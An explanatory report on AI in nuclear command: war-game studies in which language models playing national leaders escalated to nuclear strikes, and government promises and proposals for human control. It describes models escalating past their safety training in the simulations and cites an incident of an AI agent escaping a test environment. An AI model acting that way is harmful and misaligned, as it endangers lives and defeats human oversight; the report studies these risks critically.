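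Depp and Scharre also explain what careful use would involve. Suppose an algorithm is trained to recognize signs that a crew is fueling a missile. It could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch". "Fueling" describes what the algorithm detected and might prompt an analyst to look for more evidence. "Preparing to launch" is a conclusion, which may be wrong if the crew is holding an exercise. Depp and Scharre want the Pentagon to decide whether officers must see the underlying data or only the conclusion, and whether an officer may give the president an algorithm's recommendation to attack.

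They also raise the idea of using two independent AI systems, with different algorithms and training data, much as American practice requires two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. This would make it harder for an enemy to fool both systems with one trick. It would help less with the difference between peacetime and crisis data, a problem that Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies. Two systems trained on peacetime data could misread the same unusual movements in the same way.

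Cameron Vega and Eliana Johns wrote in the Bulletin in 2024 that people should teach AI how to avoid nuclear war while they still can. *Los humanos deberían enseñar a la inteligencia artificial*, a Spanish summary of their essay published by Argentina's defense university (UNDEF), also lists two dangers of using AI heavily in nuclear planning. It could erode the skills and critical thinking that people need for extreme decisions, and it could strengthen the belief that a nuclear war is winnable. Their remedies include rigorous training in nuclear strategy and a human in the loop at all times. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has also published an essay favoring a limited role for AI.

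### The King's College London war games

The idea of teaching AI restraint drew more attention in February 2026, when Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the results of a tournament between language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, modeled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

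On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The models picked their actions from 30 written descriptions, which Payne had ranked on a hidden scale.

| Type of action | Options | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | From a symbolic gesture to complete surrender |
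| Status quo | 1 | Return to positions held before the crisis |
| Non-nuclear pressure | 11 | From a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | From saying nuclear weapons are "under consideration" to one tactical strike on a military target |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | From a strike on a homeland military base to a final warning |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | Attack on the capital and population centers |

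In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached a tactical strike, the use of a nuclear weapon on the battlefield. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither copy went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns. No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game.

| Model | Games at the tactical level or above | Games at the level of strategic threats or above | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear war |
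|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Many people misread the headline figure of 95%, which is the share of games, not of decisions. AI Frontiers, for example, writes that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a LessWrong post, points out that no model chose a tactical strike or anything higher in more than about 11% of its moves. AI Frontiers also endorses a newspaper headline that called the models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, but the tournament cannot show this because no humans played.

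The figure may also overstate how often a weapon exploded, because Payne counts every action from a tactical strike upward, and two of the higher options are threats to attack cities. He mentions three strategic threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

The LessWrong post mainly criticizes the simulated accidents. To imitate the confusion of war, Payne gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more violent, but no chance of becoming milder. Accidents occurred 46 times and caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those two games and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Payne reports this himself, but elsewhere describes GPT-5.2 as willing to reach the top of the scale. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war.

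### Whether the prompts told the models to strike

The Bulletin's article on the tournament, quoted by McGowan in *AI and Nukes*, says the researchers "didn't instruct the models to escalate" or tell them to win at all costs. Harvest of Mars, a history podcast, disagrees and calls the wording of one scenario "basically baiting the AI". Payne prints the scenario prompts, so readers can check both claims.

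| Scenario | Deadline | What the prompt told the players |
|---|---|---|
| First strike | 15 turns | The enemy is about to attack, and "success requires decisive nuclear action" |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | Defeat means national destruction, so "all options must be considered" |
| Resource race | 15 turns | Whoever holds more territory at the deadline wins everything |
| Standoff | 12 turns | One side is weaker in conventional forces and must rely on nuclear deterrence |
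| Alliance test | None | Backing down will cost the leader allies |
| Power transition (two versions) | None | A declining power that backs down will face challenges worldwide |

The podcast is right about the first-strike scenario. The prompt for that scenario also said that hesitation would mean "total annihilation", and a model that followed it literally would launch. Gemini's deliberate choice of strategic nuclear war came on the fourth turn of this scenario. The Bulletin's description is therefore wrong for one of the seven scenarios.

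But that wording cannot explain most of the results. Nine games had no deadline and no prompt that called for nuclear action, and eight of them still reached the tactical level. The regime survival prompt even included a reminder that the nuclear taboo "exists for good reason".

Like the prompts, the rules of the game favored escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so concessions tended to lose ground. A large enough lead won the game. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose strategic nuclear war on the same turn, so a model could win by destroying its opponent's cities. A player trying to win had little reason to make concessions, though Payne finds their absence "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

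The printed prompts may not include everything the models were given. In its written reasoning for one power transition game, Claude cites its "role as aggressor" and an instruction that "this opportunity may not come again". Neither phrase is in the printed scenario, but Payne writes in describing the design that one state in every game was the aggressor, "pressing for advantage". Telling a player to press for advantage makes it harder to maintain that nobody encouraged the models to escalate, even though it is not an order to use nuclear weapons.

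McGowan also repeats the Bulletin's explanation that the models got past their safety training through a series of steps that each seemed safe. This fits some of the games, but not GPT-5.2's most dramatic one, in which it chose a conventional offensive on turn 18 and a campaign of nuclear strikes on turn 19.

Payne attributes such changes to deadlines. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. He suggests that safety training gave the model a high threshold for violence, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios with higher stakes, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect.

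### Other simulations and newer models

The tournament fits some earlier results. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) describes 2024 simulations at Stanford University in which older versions of ChatGPT and Claude, along with Meta's Llama 2, readily escalated and sometimes used nuclear weapons. Payne cites another 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the researchers' framing of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

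Other simulations have gone differently. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and aimed at military targets. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since Payne's tournament, and Claude Sonnet 4 was already nine months old when his paper appeared. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, September 2026) comes closest to repeating his study. League and Dawson had AI players act as Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute.

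In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, but carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that models escalate because of the objective they are given, not because they are generally inclined to. They contrast this with the explanation of Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training data that is full of writing about threats and deterrence but has much less about calming a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, which might affect escalation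 as much as the objective does.

Whether the training data or the objective is to blame would affect what Vega and Johns' advice could achieve. If it's the data, developers could teach models restraint by adding more examples of crises that ended peacefully. But if the objective is the cause, those examples might do little good for a general who asks the software how to win.

### From simulated leaders to real ones

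In all these games the models made the decisions themselves. A president who received the same output as advice could ignore it, ask for alternatives or call the other side's leader. The president would also have advisers who feared for their families, and a strike would kill real people. Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He presents his tournament as a way to study how they reason.

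A simulation can still reveal problems with the advice. If a model recommends patience when the prompt has no deadline and nuclear strikes when it has one, the officer who writes the prompt has great influence over what the president hears. Staff could test for this before a crisis by describing the same situation in several ways and checking whether the recommendation changes. They could not learn from the models alone how much the advice would sway a human leader. The undergraduate experiment on preemptive strikes against North Korea came closer to measuring that, because people made the final choice after reading what they believed was an AI's assessment.

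The models' warnings about their own limits might not protect a leader either. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure and the threat to its regime might bias its assessments "toward worst-case interpretations". Six turns later, it chose the nuclear campaign that an accident turned into strategic nuclear war. A president who read such a warning might reasonably take it as a sign of careful analysis and trust the recommendation more.

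## What governments have promised about human control

Governments have mostly responded to the risks of AI in nuclear command by promising to keep people in control. A promise that covers only the launch decision leaves a government free to use AI for the warnings and advice that come before it. None of the main promises defines human control or gives other countries a way to check it.

### From the Posture Review to the Seoul summit

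In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that the administration repeated this policy in an October 2024 framework on AI in national security. General Cotton of Strategic Command used nearly the same words in the Senate in March 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office.

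Because the promise includes the word "informing", it seems to cover early warning and decision support as well as the launch order. A satellite warning, for example, informs the president's decision. But the military can decide which actions count as "critical", and an officer who only passes on a computer's conclusion is arguably still in the loop.

France and Britain have made a similar promise to keep "human control and involvement" in the actions that inform and execute their decisions. In September 2024, a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI produced the Blueprint for Action, which applies almost the same words to nuclear weapons in general. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the document, which is not legally binding. China attended the summit but did not sign.

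### The Lima statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is narrower than the American promise of 2022 because it covers the decision but not the actions that inform it. For example, a president could order a strike because of a mistaken AI warning without violating the statement.

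Supporters see the statement as a first step between rivals who had agreed on little else about nuclear weapons or AI. The UN General Assembly later took note of it and urged other countries to make similar declarations. *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary from the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, calls it "an encouraging precedent" but points out that the leaders did not define how it should work in practice. It argues that leaders need, at a minimum, to know when AI has produced an assessment, to be able to question its assumptions and confidence levels, and to have the authority and time to disregard it.

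Critics object that the statement is non-binding and hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but to learn how a warning reaches a president they would have to examine secret software, which engineers could change after the inspectors left.

Critics also say that the two leaders ruled out only something neither of them intended to do. If AI Frontiers is right that no leader would hand the launch decision to a machine, neither side gave up anything by making the promise. But Schwartz and Horowitz expect some governments to be tempted to delegate that decision. A promise made in peacetime could not prevent this, but it could make the choice more embarrassing.

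It was unclear from the start whether the statement would lead to anything more. Ten days after Trump's inauguration, Saltini (2025) wrote in *AI and Nuclear Strategy Under Trump 2.0* that the direction of the dialogue was uncertain. By September 2026, the principle still had "no agreed definitions, rules of the road, or accountability mechanisms", according to Kimball (2026) in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wrote that the nuclear-weapon states had also failed to hold sustained discussions about how each would apply it.

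### Section 1638

In December 2024, Congress made it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The policy is in Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025. The safeguards it lists are the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision.

Only Congress can repeal the section, so it is harder to abandon than a posture review, which a new administration can replace. But it states a policy and does not ban any particular system. Its wording about human action applies to carrying out a decision, so it protects the human role in judging a warning less than the Posture Review does.

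### The UN resolution of 2025

Mexico led the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, and Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta co-sponsored it. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on November 6, 2025, and the full Assembly adopted it on December 1.

The UN General Assembly's official text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), covers much more than the Lima statement. In it, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies explaining how they will do this, and to tell relevant forums about them voluntarily, as far as national security allows. The resolution is not legally binding.

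The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, six nuclear-armed countries voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic joined them. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan appear to have abstained.

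The United States, Britain and France voted against a resolution that quotes their own promises with approval. One possible reason is that the resolution demands human control over whole systems, not just over decisions as they had promised, and calls on governments to explain how they will meet that demand. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, suggests that the major nuclear powers wanted to avoid future commitments that might limit their strategy.

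The American delegation did explain its vote against a broader resolution on military AI, which the committee approved on the same day. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the delegation objected to "creating a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, so its position on UN involvement had changed under Trump. But it could oppose UN rules and still stand by the Lima statement, which was an understanding between two governments.

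India did not support the resolution, but its position may be close to it. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, compares the resolution with a statement India made to the Conference on Disarmament in 2026 and finds that both put human judgment at the core of nuclear decisions.

The table compares what each promise covers.

| Promise | Who made or backed it | What people must control | Legal force |
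|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Critical actions that inform or execute the president's decision | National policy |
| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 countries, not China | Critical actions that inform or execute decisions on nuclear use | None |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | US Congress | The carrying out of the president's decision | Statement of policy in law |
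| UN resolution, December 2025 | 118 countries, with no nuclear-weapon state in favor | Nuclear command, control and communications as a whole | None |

The Bulletin covered the resolution in Alice Saltini's article *Lessons from the UN's first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control*. A Bulletin newsletter, reproduced in CND Salisbury's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, December 22nd 2025* (2025), describes the vote as perhaps best read as "an initial test case". CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026) quotes a longer Bulletin passage, probably from the same article, which calls the resolution "a major steppingstone" because it moves the debate beyond keeping humans in control of launch decisions and toward how AI could fuel unintended escalation at earlier stages.

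That description of the text is fair, but the countries that would have to change their systems did not vote for it. A year later, on December 4, 2026, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. Lederer (2026), in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

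### The Chicago and Rome declarations

Nobel laureates have asked for more than most governments have promised. At an assembly in Chicago in July 2025, they issued a declaration on preventing nuclear war. More than 200 people took part in a second assembly in Castel Gandolfo and Rome in July 2026, and over a dozen laureates signed the Rome Declaration on July 16.

The signatories of the Rome Declaration ask for meaningful human control, longer decision times, better crisis communications and reviews of nuclear safeguards. Their most ambitious request is for a treaty against "the reckless integration of artificial intelligence" into nuclear command, control and launch systems. They also treat the AI and nuclear arms races as one problem, warning that both must be disarmed "before they define the next century as well" (quoted in Adibuah, 2026, *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI,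 nuclear disarmament*).

The Rome Declaration covers more subjects than the Chicago declaration, including autonomous weapons and new models of digital development, but the Chicago declaration's proposals on human control and decision time are more specific, according to the European Leadership Network commentary. The proposed treaty would depend heavily on the meaning of "reckless". A government could accept the ban and insist that its own use of AI was careful, unless the negotiators agreed on tests that a system had to pass.

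The commentary favors a treaty in the long run but recommends starting with measures that governments can adopt sooner. Governments could exchange their national principles on human control, give notice of military exercises that involve autonomous systems, and set up procedures for communicating about AI incidents. The physicist David Gross, one of the laureates, said at the signing that the requests were simple and that people had heard them before, according to ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*.

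In the Bulletin, Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin reported the assembly's warning that combining AI with nuclear weapons was rapidly eroding human control over existential decisions, and its call for the public to mobilize. The Bulletin had ties to the assembly it was covering. Mecklin, the magazine's editor-in-chief, moderated the panel on AI in nuclear weapon systems, where Kimball was one of the speakers. Another speaker at the assembly, Daniel Holz of the University of Chicago, has chaired the Bulletin's Science and Security Board.

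### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a broad, independent examination of whether nuclear weapons and their supporting systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Governments would repeat it periodically. The United States carried out one at the end of the Cold War.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. Reviewers would therefore have to trace where AI output enters a system and who relies on it. They could feed in corrupted data to see whether anyone notices, and confirm that a named person can interrupt the process.

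Each country could conduct a review alone, without revealing secrets to a rival, which makes this one of the easiest proposals to adopt. But secrecy also limits a review's value to other countries. China could learn that the United States had completed a review but not whether it had fixed the weaknesses.

### A numerical limit on risk

An article in War on the Rocks argues that states should "move beyond mere prescriptive commitments to human oversight". One alternative is to set a maximum probability of an accidental launch and let engineers decide how to stay below it. Nuclear power regulators already reason this way. The US regulator uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per year for severe damage to a reactor's core.

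Analysts would list the ways an accident could happen, estimate the probability of each step, and combine the probabilities. In the earlier hypothetical, officers reject 90% of the attack detector's false alarms, so one gets through about every 274 years. If a president acted on one in 100 of these, an accidental launch would occur about once in 27,000 years. To meet a limit of one in a million per year, the system would have to be about 37 times safer. If reliance on AI reduced the officers' rejection rate to 50%, the system would have to be more than 180 times safer.

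The advantage is that a government could no longer just say "a human is in the loop" and would have to estimate how often that human catches an error. The weakness is that nobody can check such a small probability against experience. If the risk had been constant, 80 years without an accidental launch would show with 95% confidence only that it was below about 4% a year. The estimate would therefore rest on assumptions about human behavior and about faults that affect several safeguards at once.

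### Technical firebreaks

The Arms Control Association proposes a firebreak, a barrier that keeps an error in one system from spreading to another, between early-warning systems and the systems that authorize nuclear use. A person would have to carry information from one to the other, so neither a false alarm nor corrupted warning software could automatically generate a launch order.

Kimball also suggests technical talks on automated firebreaks that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. The European Leadership Network commentary recommends several layers of barriers to keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their assigned role. It cites a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. According to the commentary, the incident shows that assurances about a model's behavior are not enough, though not that an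 AI could penetrate nuclear command.

Firebreaks would stop a machine from acting on its own error, but a person could still believe the error. They also conflict with the Pentagon's plans. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's program for linking conventional command networks lists integration with nuclear command, where "appropriate", as a main line of effort.

### Longer decision times

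Governments could give leaders more time by making weapons slower to launch. Engineers might store warheads apart from missiles, or install devices that take hours to remove. Kimball proposes moving away from plans for prompt retaliation. The European Leadership Network commentary proposes testing hotlines regularly so that leaders could ask about an ambiguous signal before responding.

The proposal would help whether a false warning came from AI, a faulty satellite or a person. Outsiders can also inspect physical changes to missiles more easily than changes to software. The main objection is that land-based missiles might be destroyed before crews could make them ready, so the proposal is safer for a country that can rely on submarines to retaliate. In a crisis, each side might also see the other's preparations as a sign of attack and hurry to complete its own.

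### A two-person rule

American launch crews already follow a two-person rule, and the laureates' proposal would extend it to the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the United States, the president could no longer make that decision alone, and another official, such as the vice president, would have to agree. The government would also need a list of substitutes for that official, because an attack might kill them or cut off communications.

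The value of the rule depends on where the two people get their information. Suppose each would wrongly accept half of all false alarms. If they judged independently, they would both accept only a quarter. If they relied on the same AI summary and always reached the same conclusion, they would still accept half. To get the full benefit, the government would have to brief the second person separately, from different sensors or analysts, within the same few minutes.
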